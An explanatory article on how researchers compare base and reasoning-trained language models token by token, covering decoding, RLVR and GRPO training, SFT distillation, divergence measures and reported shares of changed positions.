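# Token-level differences between base and reasoning-trained language models

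## What is compared when two models read the same text?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. A model with only this training is a base model. Developers often train it further to work through a problem in long written steps before answering. The resulting reasoning-trained model does much better at mathematics and programming than its base model. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that one such model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

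One way to find out what reasoning training changed is to give the base model and the trained model the same partial text and compare what each would write next, at every point of a solution. After reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards correct answers, the two models agree at most of these points. This is puzzling because accuracy rises so much, and it raises the question of whether, and in what sense, reasoning training is a shallow change.

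### Tokens, prefixes and decoding

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at somewhere between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. The prompt plus everything written so far is the prefix. From the prefix the model computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

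$$\pi(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

This list of probabilities, the next-token distribution, is the model's only output. Picking one token from it is a separate step called decoding. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest probability, called the greedy token. Sampling picks a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. The chosen token is then added to the prefix, the model computes a new distribution, and the cycle repeats until the chosen token is an end marker.

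The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Products shrink fast. If the greedy token had probability 0.45 at each of ten steps, a sampled text would follow the greedy path about once in 2,900 tries. Sampling also has a weakness at the other end of the list, where thousands of implausible tokens each keep a sliver of probability. Suppose they hold 3% between them. Over 500 tokens the model is then almost certain to draw at least one, and everything after it has to build on the mistake. Most systems therefore cut off the tail before drawing, or lower the temperature, a number $T$ that reshapes the distribution:

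$$\pi^{(T)}(v) \propto \pi(v)^{1/T}$$

At temperature $T = 1$, the model's token probabilities are unchanged, and as $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. At $T = 0.6$, a token twice as likely as another becomes about 3.2 times as likely. The same base model can therefore look better or worse at mathematics depending on how someone decodes it.

Written steps help because each one becomes part of the prefix for the next. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that large models given a few worked solutions in the prompt wrote out their own intermediate steps and solved many more word problems. When the model instead wrote a row of dots, which gave it extra computation but no content, its accuracy was about the same as without any steps.

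### Learning from one's own attempts or from another model's text

Wei and colleagues changed only the prompt. Reasoning training changes the model itself, and it comes in two main kinds.

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). In RLVR, the model attempts a problem and earns a reward only if a program finds its final answer correct. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in successful attempts and lowers it for those in failed attempts. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way directly from a base model, with sixteen attempts per question. It also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format, but did not grade the intermediate steps.

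The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem, and this, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, removes the need for a second model that estimates how well an attempt is going. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, attempt $i$ gets the advantage

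$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

If four of sixteen attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, whether or not the token affected the outcome. If all sixteen attempts succeed or all fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

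GRPO limits how far a model changes during training in two ways. A clip stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it has grown by a set proportion, usually 20%, within a round of updates. A penalty also discourages drift from a reference copy of the model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which captures how much two distributions differ. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, changes both. With the usual clip, a token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. DAPO raises the limit on increases to 28% and leaves the limit on decreases at 20%, so that rare tokens can rise somewhat faster. It also drops the KL penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway. With these and other changes, such as skipping problems on which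 every attempt gets the same result, the base model Qwen2.5-32B reached 50% on AIME 2024, compared with 30% under plain GRPO.

In SFT (supervised fine-tuning) distillation, a stronger model, the teacher, writes solutions, and the student learns to reproduce them token by token. The student makes no attempts of its own, and no answers are checked. At each position, training raises the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the teacher's earlier tokens. This is the pretraining objective applied to new text. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes the best-known case, DeepSeek's R1-Distill models. DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning smaller Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs, about 800,000 samples for the Qwen students, without reinforcement learning on the students.

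RLVR and training on a teacher's text differ in whose text the model learns from. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that algorithms like RLVR learn only from samples of the current model. A phrase that the model would produce once in a million attempts will almost never appear among sixteen samples, so RLVR will almost never reward it. A teacher's text may use that phrase often, and the student's loss is highest on the teacher's tokens to which the student assigned the lowest probability.

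Many well-known models are trained with both supervised training and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, unlike R1-Zero, went through supervised training, then reinforcement learning, then another round of each. Isolating the effect of one procedure requires comparing a base model with a descendant that went through only that procedure.

### One short solution, position by position

A short arithmetic problem from Wei and colleagues can illustrate the comparison. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now? Suppose the reasoning-trained model writes, "They had 23 − 20 = 3 left. Wait, they also bought 6. So 3 + 6 = 9."

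1. The researcher saves this text and from now on treats it as fixed.
2. At each position, both models receive the same prefix, which is the question plus the saved text up to that point. Each returns its next-token distribution. Neither model writes anything.
3. The researcher compares the two distributions, moves on by one token of the saved text, and repeats.

When the prefix ends in "23 − 20 =", both models put nearly all their probability on "3", so they agree. When the prefix ends in "3 left.", the base model might give 0.55 to "So", 0.20 to "They" and 0.10 to "Wait", while the trained model gives 0.60 to "Wait" and 0.25 to "So" (these numbers are invented). This is a disagreement position because the greedy tokens differ. The saved text continues with "Wait", so both models make their next prediction from a prefix that includes it, and the base model may well agree with the trained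 model on every remaining token.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) examines 19 competition problems that a base model failed in all sixteen attempts but solved at least once when the RL-trained model supplied some of the tokens. Where the two models disagreed, the trained model chose "Wait" 30 times when the base model's greedy token was the symbol that opens a section heading, 20 times when it was "So", and 8 times when it was "But".

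Both models read the same text because solutions they wrote separately would be hard to compare token by token. After the first differing token, the two prefixes are different texts, so the fortieth token of one solution has no counterpart in the other. A single early difference would make everything after it look different too. With a shared text, the comparison at each position shows only how the two models respond to identical information.

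To compare two models on the same text, someone has to choose the text. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, uses responses written by the trained model, so it measures how far the base model would have to adapt to imitate the trained one. Text written by the base model has different prefixes and could give a different count. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) looks at both kinds of text. Comparing greedy tokens is also a coarse test, because two models can share a greedy token even when one gives it a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.50. Most studies therefore measure a distance between the whole distributions. Comparing models on the same text predates this literature, as Lin and colleagues did it in 2023 with models tuned for chat.

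### Accuracy, coverage and recovery

*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) examines which points in the text cause the performance gap between base and reasoning models. Answering this requires a measure of performance, because a list of disagreements between the models does not show which ones matter.

The plainest is pass@1, the average accuracy of a single attempt. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of $k$ attempts solves. If a model solves a given problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) sets out, its expected pass@k on that problem is

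$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With $p = 0.05$ this is 5% for one attempt, 56% for sixteen and 99.9% for 128. In practice researchers draw $N$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate pass@k by one minus the chance that $k$ attempts picked from the $N$ are all wrong:

$$1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

Two correct attempts out of sixteen give an estimated pass@8 of about 77%.

Pass@k can overstate or understate what a model can solve. If $p$ is even slightly above zero, pass@k tends to one as $k$ grows. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large $k$ even random tokens would produce a correct solution, so they rely on $k$ in the hundreds or low thousands. Conversely, a problem unsolved after 128 attempts may be solved on the 500th, and *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) cautions that coverage at a finite $k$ does not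 show everything a model can produce. Lucky guesses can also inflate pass@k, because a checker that tests only the final number will accept a right answer from wrong reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the 25 grade-school problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of them at least one solution was sound, so guessing explains little there. On the harder AIME problems they found sound reasoning for five of six.

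Many experiments alter the base model's output or its internal workings and ask how much of the trained model's advantage comes back. The recovery rate expresses the result as a share of the gap:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the intervention} - \text{base accuracy}}{\text{trained accuracy} - \text{base accuracy}}$$

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) add steering vectors to a base model at selected positions. These vectors are directions in the model's internal activations that bring about a behaviour. On a set of grade-school problems, one base model scored 69.5%, the steered version 95.5% and the trained model 97.2%, so steering closed 26.0 of the 27.7 points between the base and trained models, or about 94% of the gap. In some of their results this share exceeds 100% because the steered model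 beats the trained one, and in others it is negative because steering lowers accuracy. Their smallest pair of models reached 107% on one test, but the gap there was under ten points, so a single point of accuracy moves the share by more than ten percentage points. They also decoded the base and steered models greedily but sampled from the trained one, so the gap includes any difference due to decoding.

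### Four meanings of "shallow"

An older dispute shows how leaving such a word undefined can lead people to argue about different claims. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and that later training mostly teaches it which style to use. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that the hypothesis never had a precise definition. Supporters pointed to how few training examples a model needs, how few of its parameters have to change, or how much a good prompt can do without training. Critics took the hypothesis to predict that performance should level off after a little training, and showed that it often doesn't. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose measuring the length of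 the shortest program that, given the model's weights, reaches a chosen score on a task.

For reasoning training, "shallow" could mean any of the following:

1. Few positions change. Along a shared text, the two models' predictions differ noticeably at only a small share of tokens.
2. The new choices were already likely. Where the trained model prefers a different token, that token stood near the top of the base model's list, as "Wait" does in the apple example, in third place.
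3. The mechanisms already existed. The base model can already carry out the operations that reasoning consists of, such as checking a result or backtracking, and training affects only when it uses them.
4. The same problems were already solvable. Given enough attempts, the base model finds a right answer to whatever the trained model can solve.

Counting the positions where the two models' tokens differ shows whether training changed only a few, and the base model's ranking of the new tokens shows whether it already gave them high probability. Claims about mechanisms require experiments on the model's internals, and claims about which problems a model can solve require pass@k.

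The share of tokens that training changes, the probability the base model gives to the new tokens, and the set of problems each model can solve cannot be inferred from one another. Training could change one token in a hundred, with each new token being one the base model would almost never write. A base model can also give a reasonable probability to every token in a solution and still almost never produce the whole solution. Suppose a solution depends on thirty particular choices and the base model gives each of them a probability of 0.1, which might well put them all among its top three. It would make all thirty about once in $10^{30}$ attempts, so unless there is an easier route to the answer, pass@k would be close to zero at any feasible k. A model trained to lay out its solutions in a new format, on the other hand, could differ from its base at many positions without solving any new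 problems.

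## How is the difference at one token measured?

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared chat models with their base models to test the superficial alignment hypothesis. The shared text was the greedy answer of a chat-tuned model such as Llama-2-7b-chat. At each position they sorted the vocabulary by the base model's probabilities and looked up where the chat model's token stood. They called this place the token's base rank and used it to divide positions into three classes:

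- **Unshifted:** base rank 1, so both models have the same greedy token.
- **Marginal:** base rank 2 or 3, so the base model prefers another token but could still have sampled this one.
- **Shifted:** base rank above 3, so the base model would probably not have written this token.

Over 1,000 test questions, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted, and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal. Across three pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each, 5% to 7% of tokens were shifted. Most shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. The tokens that stated an answer's facts were mostly unshifted, and Lin and colleagues took this as strong support for the hypothesis.

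The two models' prompts differed, though. The chat model got its official prompt format, with instructions to be helpful, honest and safe, while the base model got a plain template with the question under a heading. Some of the safety warnings may therefore come from the instructions rather than the training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* avoids this by giving every model the same prompt.

A token's base rank is also a poor guide to its probability. If the base model gives its first choice a probability of 0.98, its second choice can have only 0.01 and still count as marginal. If the model spreads its probability over ten plausible words, the fifth can have 0.09 and count as shifted. Lin and colleagues' figures therefore show how the base model ranks the tokens, but not how much training changed their probabilities.

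### Distances between two distributions

Let $p$ be the base model's next-token distribution after some prefix, and $q$ the trained model's distribution after the same prefix. The KL divergence, which GRPO uses as a penalty during training, comes in two directions:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} \qquad\qquad D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_v q(v)\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

The KL divergences $D(p\,\|\,q)$ and $D(q\,\|\,p)$ both average a log ratio of the base model's probabilities $p$ and the trained model's probabilities $q$. $D(p\,\|\,q)$ averages over the tokens the base model would draw, and $D(q\,\|\,p)$ over those the trained model would draw. Natural logarithms give values in nats. Both divergences are zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise, but their values can differ greatly. Suppose training raises one token's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 and shrinks all the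 others in proportion. $D(q\,\|\,p)$ is then about 2.76 nats, because the trained model often picks a token that the base model almost never would. $D(p\,\|\,q)$ is about 0.69 nats, because the tokens the base model usually picks have roughly halved in probability.

KL divergence has no upper limit, so a few extreme positions can dominate an average over thousands. It becomes infinite if the first distribution gives some probability to a token and the second gives it none. For these reasons *Sparse but Critical* uses the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

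$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12 D(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q)$$

JS has the same value whichever distribution comes first, and it never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.693 nats. For the token whose probability rose from 0.001 to 0.5, JS is about 0.21. *Sparse but Critical* classifies a position as high-divergence when JS is above 0.1, roughly a seventh of the maximum.

Both KL and JS give the size of a change at a position, but not which tokens gained and which lost. The log-probability difference does, for one token at a time:

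$$\Delta(v) = \log q(v) - \log p(v)$$

A positive $\Delta$ means training made the token more likely. Because $\Delta$ is a log ratio, it does not show how likely the token was to begin with. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 has a $\Delta$ of +2.30, although neither model would normally generate it.

### One position under several rules

Suppose that at some point in a solution only four tokens are possible (the numbers are invented):

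| Token | Base model | Trained model | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.45 | 0.20 | −0.81 |
| Wait | 0.30 | 0.65 | +0.77 |
| Therefore | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.69 |
| The | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

The greedy token changes from "So" to "Wait", so this is a disagreement position. In Lin and colleagues' scheme it is marginal, since "Wait" has base rank 2. Working through the base model's direction of the KL divergence gives

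$$D(p\,\|\,q) = 0.45\log\tfrac{0.45}{0.20} + 0.30\log\tfrac{0.30}{0.65} + 0.20\log\tfrac{0.20}{0.10} + 0 \approx 0.27$$

With these numbers, the KL divergence in the other direction also happens to be about 0.27 nats. The JS divergence is about 0.066, which is below 0.1. This position would be counted as a disagreement but not as a high-divergence position.

JS can also be high when both models have the same greedy token. If that token's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.95 and the others shrink in proportion, JS is about 0.14. In *Sparse but Critical*, the two models share a greedy token at around 30% of the high-divergence positions. So the percentage of tokens with different greedy choices and the percentage above a JS threshold measure different things, even for the same two models and text.

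Researchers choose the threshold. *Sparse but Critical* uses values from 0.002 to 0.1 in its token-replacement experiments, depending on the models and the test. With a threshold of 0.05, the position in the table would count as high-divergence.

### Separating disagreement from uncertainty

Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. In the table, the base model's entropy is about 1.19 nats and the trained model's is about 0.98. Each entropy is calculated from only one model's probabilities, so two models can have the same entropy even if they favor different tokens. If the base model gives "So" 0.9 and "Wait" 0.1, and the trained model gives "So" 0.1 and "Wait" 0.9, both have an entropy of about 0.33 nats.

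Cross-entropy involves both models. It is the average surprise, in nats, of the trained model at tokens the base model would draw:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_v p(v)\log q(v) = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$$

The second equality follows from writing $\log q(v)$ as $\log p(v)$ minus $\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$. In the example, 1.19 nats of base entropy plus 0.27 of KL divergence gives a cross-entropy of 1.46. More than four fifths of the score comes from the base model's uncertainty and would remain if the trained model assigned the same probabilities as the base model.

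Cross-entropy can rank positions in the wrong order. If both models have exactly the base distribution from the table, the cross-entropy is 1.19 even though the models don't differ. At another position, suppose the base model gives "So" 0.99 and "Wait" 0.01, while the trained model gives them 0.40 and 0.60. The most likely token has changed from "So" to "Wait", but the cross-entropy is lower, at 0.91.

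*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* measures disagreement mainly by cross-entropy. It reports that the tokens with the highest disagreement overlap strongly with those where the base model is most uncertain, and treats this as evidence that disagreement marks the difficult decisions. The cross-entropy formula guarantees some of that overlap. The paper's replacement method also works with the KL divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)$ in place of cross-entropy, but the choice affects how many tokens the method replaces. With thresholds calibrated in the same way, the stricter cross-entropy setting replaced about 4% of tokens and the stricter KL setting about 8%.

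Its main comparison is between a base model with 0.6 billion parameters and a reasoning model with 8 billion, so the disagreement reflects the difference in size as well as the training.

Other studies link the base model's uncertainty to changes at a token without using cross-entropy. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the two models' greedy tokens and finds that the base model's entropy is much higher where they differ than where they match. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* finds that the base model's confidence alone can predict which positions have a high KL divergence.

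For greedy tokens, though, some link between uncertainty and a changed top token is expected whatever the training does. If a base model gives its top two tokens probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, almost any change to the model could swap them, while only a large change would displace a token at 0.97. To show that reinforcement learning specifically affects uncertain positions, a study would have to compare it with another change of similar size, such as random noise added to the scores. KL and JS are less affected by this problem because a swap between two nearly equal tokens barely raises either.

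### What the direction adds

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* argues that measuring only the size of the change misses its most informative part, the direction. It plots histograms of entropy, KL divergence and $\Delta$ for tokens in texts written by base models and by their RLVR-trained versions. The entropy and KL histograms are nearly identical for the two kinds of text, but the $\Delta$ histograms have two separate tails, with positive values for tokens that are more probable under the trained model and negative values for tokens that are more probable under the base model.

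The separation is partly built into the measure. The average of $\Delta$ over tokens that the trained model would draw is $D(q\,\|\,p)$, which cannot be negative. Over tokens that the base model would draw, the average is $-D(p\,\|\,q)$, which cannot be positive. In the table these averages are about +0.27 and −0.27. Any two models that differ will show some separation, even if the difference has nothing to do with reasoning.

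So the two tails do not show that $\Delta$ finds the tokens that matter. The paper's better evidence comes from replacing tokens, where selecting by $\Delta$ reached the trained model's accuracy with the fewest replacements. Unlike KL and JS, $\Delta$ depends on which token the text contains. If the saved text continued with "The" at the position in the table, $\Delta$ would be zero there, while KL and JS would be unchanged.

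### Whose text supplies the prefix

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), like *Sparse but Critical*, uses text written by the trained model. It looks up each token's rank under the original model and records how far the rank has shifted. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* and *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* start from text written by the base model and identify the token the other model would most likely have produced at each point.

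A base model can agree with a trained model's text much more than its own writing would suggest. As in the apple example, the prefix already contains the trained model's earlier choices, and the base model has learned to continue whatever kind of text it is given. If a solution begins as a careful worked argument, the base model is likely to continue it as one. *RAST* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter base model, given the text of its RL-trained counterpart, recovered 95.22% of that text's path.

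Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, show how much can depend on the opening alone. They let one model begin a solution and another finish it, using the base model Olmo-3-7B and an RL-trained version of it. The switch came two tokens after the first blank line. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy was:

| Opening written by | Rest written by | Accuracy |
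|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | RL-trained model | 43.7% |
| RL-trained model | RL-trained model | 75.1% |
| RL-trained model | Base model | 77.7% |

The base model did at least as well as the RL-trained model when continuing from the trained model's opening, and the trained model did barely better than the base model when continuing from the base model's opening. A token-by-token comparison on the trained model's text would show close agreement after the first few tokens, but the base model often never reaches the prefixes where the two agree when it generates text on its own.

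Wang and colleagues also measured both directions of KL divergence on both kinds of text. In each case the divergence was largest near the start and fell sharply afterwards, so for these models the broad pattern did not depend on the source of the text, although exact counts still could.

There is also a mathematical reason to match the text to the direction of the divergence. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the probabilities that the base and trained models give to whole responses, and let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be their next-token distributions at position $t$. *Sparse but Critical* derives the general rule behind this identity:

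$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\left[\sum_t D(q_t\,\|\,p_t)\right]$$

Summing $D(q_t\,\|\,p_t)$ over text written by the trained model gives the divergence between the two models' whole responses. Summing $D(p_t\,\|\,q_t)$ gives the divergence in the opposite direction, but the text has to come from the base model. Other combinations of direction and text still measure the difference at each position, but their sum is not the divergence between whole responses.

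The sum can also be large when every term is small. An average of 0.01 nats per token over 5,000 tokens adds up to 50 nats. The trained model's responses would then be, on geometric average, about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times as likely under the trained model as under the base model.

Using each trained model's own text makes it harder to compare training methods. If one model was trained by reinforcement learning and another by SFT distillation, each comparison scores the base model on different text. The distilled model may write in its teacher's style, which is less familiar to the base model. *Sparse but Critical* notes that the style of the SFT model's responses may make the base model look more uncertain on them. Scoring all three models on one shared set of texts would remove the difference in prefixes, although someone would still have to choose the texts.

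Text from the base model also has problems, because the model can get stuck repeating itself. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* shows a response in which the base model repeats the same wrong solution until it reaches the length limit. Both models can probably predict the next word of a passage they have just read several times, so a long loop may add hundreds of positions where they agree but the text makes no progress on the problem.

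### Truncation, near-ties and tokenisation

Top-p sampling is a common way to exclude unlikely tokens. It keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value, sets all other probabilities to zero and rescales those that remain. *Sparse but Critical* samples its competition solutions with a top-p of 0.7 and normally computes JS on the truncated distributions, so that the measure reflects what each model could have written.

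Truncation can turn a small difference near the cut-off into a large one. In the example above, both models keep "So" and "Wait", and JS rises only from 0.066 to 0.070. If the trained model's probability for "Wait" is raised from 0.65 to 0.71 and its probability for "So" is lowered to 0.14, JS on the full distributions is 0.094, still below the threshold. But after truncation the trained model keeps only "Wait", with probability 1, and JS rises to 0.27. $D(p\,\|\,q)$ becomes infinite, because "So" still has nonzero probability under the base model but zero probability under the trained model.

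Truncation can also hide a change. If a token has a probability of 0.72 under the base model and 0.99 under the trained model, both truncated distributions contain only that token and JS is zero. *Sparse but Critical* repeated its measurements without truncating the distributions, and with top-p values of 0.8 and 0.9 for sampling. Most positions still had a divergence near zero, so truncation does not explain the overall result. It can, however, change how a particular position is classified.

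Greedy comparisons have a different weakness, because a small change in probability can alter the result when the top two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the chat model calls Superman's creators "two American comic book artists". For the last word, it gave "artists" 48.35% and "writers" 45.42%, while the base model gave "writers" 58.21% and "artists" 13.19%. The position is classed as marginal because "artists" ranks third in the base model. If the chat model had shifted 1.5 percentage points from "artists" to "writers", the position would have been classed as unshifted, even though the probability of "artists" would still have been more than triple its base value.

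When two tokens are this close, even rounding can change which one the model picks. Du, Khan and Zhou (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models on the same prompts and hardware in two 16-bit number formats. Between 49% and 100% of prompts gave different greedy outputs, depending on the model and the test. Whether a token flipped depended mainly on how large the gap between the top two scores was relative to how far rounding moved them. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) kept the number format fixed and varied other parts of the computing set-up. With one 16-bit format, over 90% of a reasoning model's answers diverged somewhere, compared with 2.2% with 32-bit numbers.

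These figures count whole answers with at least one difference, so the share of affected tokens is far smaller. If answers were 1,000 tokens long and every token had the same independent chance of flipping, a 0.23% chance would make 90% of answers diverge. Rounding errors at that rate could not explain why two models disagree at several percent of positions, though they would matter more if the models disagreed at only 1%. Using 32-bit numbers, or ignoring flips where the top two tokens are nearly tied, would remove most of this effect.

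Finally, the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. A vocabulary may have one token for a full stop followed by a blank line, as well as separate tokens for each. If one model prefers the combined token and the other prefers the separate ones, a greedy comparison counts a disagreement even though the text is the same. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* checked for this in 38 successful solutions that combined the two models' tokens. Of 9,472 replacements, 373, or about 4%, changed only how the text was divided into tokens.

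## How many tokens change, and does the training method matter?

Reinforcement learning noticeably changes a model's predictions at between 1% and 17% of token positions, depending on the training recipe and the counting method. Supervised training on another model's solutions changes predictions at more positions.

Most of the figures come from four studies. *Sparse but Critical* compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it, one with DAPO and one with SimpleRL, an open recipe that uses GRPO with tighter limits on change. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* covers four pairs of smaller models. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* trains one base model with GRPO and, separately, by SFT distillation. *The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) also uses both methods, mainly on programming-contest problems rewritten as everyday word problems.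 Its starting models had already been post-trained, so its figures show what a further round of training changes.

The table's figures are comparable only within a study, because the studies differ in models, texts and measures.

| Study | Starting model and training | Text | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sparse but Critical* | Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO | Trained model's, AIME 2024 | JS not near zero | under 17% |
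| *Sparse but Critical* | Qwen2.5-32B, SimpleRL | Trained model's, AIME 2024 | JS not near zero | under 2% |
| *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | Base model's, MATH-500 | Greedy token differs | 2.1% |
| *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* | Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | Base model's, MATH-500 | Greedy token differs | 1.0% |
| *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* | Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | Base model's, MATH-500 | Greedy token differs | 4.1% |
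| *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* | Qwen3-4B, GRPO | Base model's, MATH-500 | Greedy token differs | 2.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Post-trained model, GRPO | Trained model's, reasoning and maths tests | Greedy token differs | 4.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Post-trained model, SFT | Trained model's, reasoning and maths tests | Greedy token differs | 21.1% |
| *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* | Qwen3-14B-Base, GRPO | Answers to MATH-500 | KL divergence | 0.084 |
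| *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* | Qwen3-14B-Base, SFT | Answers to MATH-500 | KL divergence | 0.372 |

The first two rows include positions where the probabilities changed but the greedy token did not, so a greedy comparison would probably give DAPO a figure below 17%.

Small percentages also add up over a long response. In a 3,000-token solution, 1% is 30 positions and 17% is about 500.

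### Recipes, limits and training time

The share of changed positions varies a lot among reinforcement learning recipes. SimpleRL raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from about 8% to 26%, while DAPO raised it to 45% and changed a larger share of positions. But the two recipes used different training data, and each model was scored on its own solutions, so this comparison alone can't show that larger gains require more changes.

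The two Qwen2.5-7B rows are easier to compare because both use greedy text from the same base model. The greedy token differed at 1.0% of positions after GRPO and at 4.1% after proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that uses a second model to estimate how well an attempt is going. The trained models come from separate projects with their own data and settings, so the fourfold difference may not be entirely due to the algorithm.

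*Sparse but Critical* also reports a more controlled test, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with DAPO twice on the same data, once with DAPO's usual 28% limit on increases in a token's probability and once with the older 20% limit. The tighter limit left more positions almost unchanged, but JS values were higher where predictions changed substantially.

Changes can be rare even without a KL penalty. DAPO has no such penalty, yet the difference from the base model was near zero at over 83% of positions. Most positions also changed little in a Qwen3-8B model trained with DAPO for nearly twice as many steps as the 7B model. The same was true of Mistral-Small-24B after SimpleRL, and of the 32B DAPO model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

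*Sparse but Critical* scored intermediate checkpoints of the 7B model on the same text, generated by the final model at step 200. JS divergence rose throughout training. The 95th and 99th percentiles rose faster than the lower ones, so the gap between the most changed positions and the rest kept widening.

The study also checked how early in training the final set of divergent positions appeared. It compared each checkpoint's set with the final one by dividing the number of positions in both sets by the number in at least one. This overlap rose slowly for most of training, then sharply near the end.

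The late jump could come from how overlap is measured rather than from training suddenly finding the important positions. The final checkpoint overlaps completely with itself, so the curve has to end at 100%. A fixed threshold can also make a gradual change look sudden. If a position's JS climbs steadily from 0 to 0.12 over 200 steps, it crosses a threshold of 0.1 only at about step 167.

### How new are the changed choices?

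When training changes the most likely token, the new one may be the base model's second choice or a token that the base model almost never writes. One way to distinguish these cases is to calculate the share of tokens that appear in both models' lists of the $k$ most likely tokens. If training only swaps the first two tokens, the lists share nothing at $k = 1$ and everything at $k = 2$.

*Sparse but Critical* found roughly this pattern at high-divergence positions, where JS is above 0.1. The overlap jumped between $k = 1$ and $k = 2$. From $k = 2$ onwards it averaged over 80% for SimpleRL and slightly less for DAPO.

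At these positions, the trained model's greedy token was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time under DAPO and over 90% under SimpleRL. Both figures include the roughly 30% of positions where the greedy token didn't change. Among the greedy tokens that did change, about 71% under DAPO and 86% under SimpleRL had ranked second or third in the base model. Up to about three in ten changed tokens under DAPO had therefore ranked fourth or lower, compared with fewer than two in ten across all these positions.

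*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* finds smaller changes. Across its four model pairs, where the base and trained models disagreed, the trained model's preferred token had an average base rank between 2.1 and 2.4. According to the abstract, the promoted token is always in the base model's top five, but the results table lists exceptions at 0.01% to 0.12% of all positions, or about 1% of the disagreements after GRPO and 3% after PPO. The two studies differ partly because a JS threshold selects large changes, while a count of greedy disagreements also includes near-ties that a tiny shift could flip.

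Base probability measures novelty more directly than rank does. Under DAPO, the trained model's greedy token had a base probability below 0.01 at about 5% of high-divergence positions, compared with almost none under SimpleRL. In the clip test, the looser limit produced more such cases, as expected from a change designed to let rare tokens gain probability faster.

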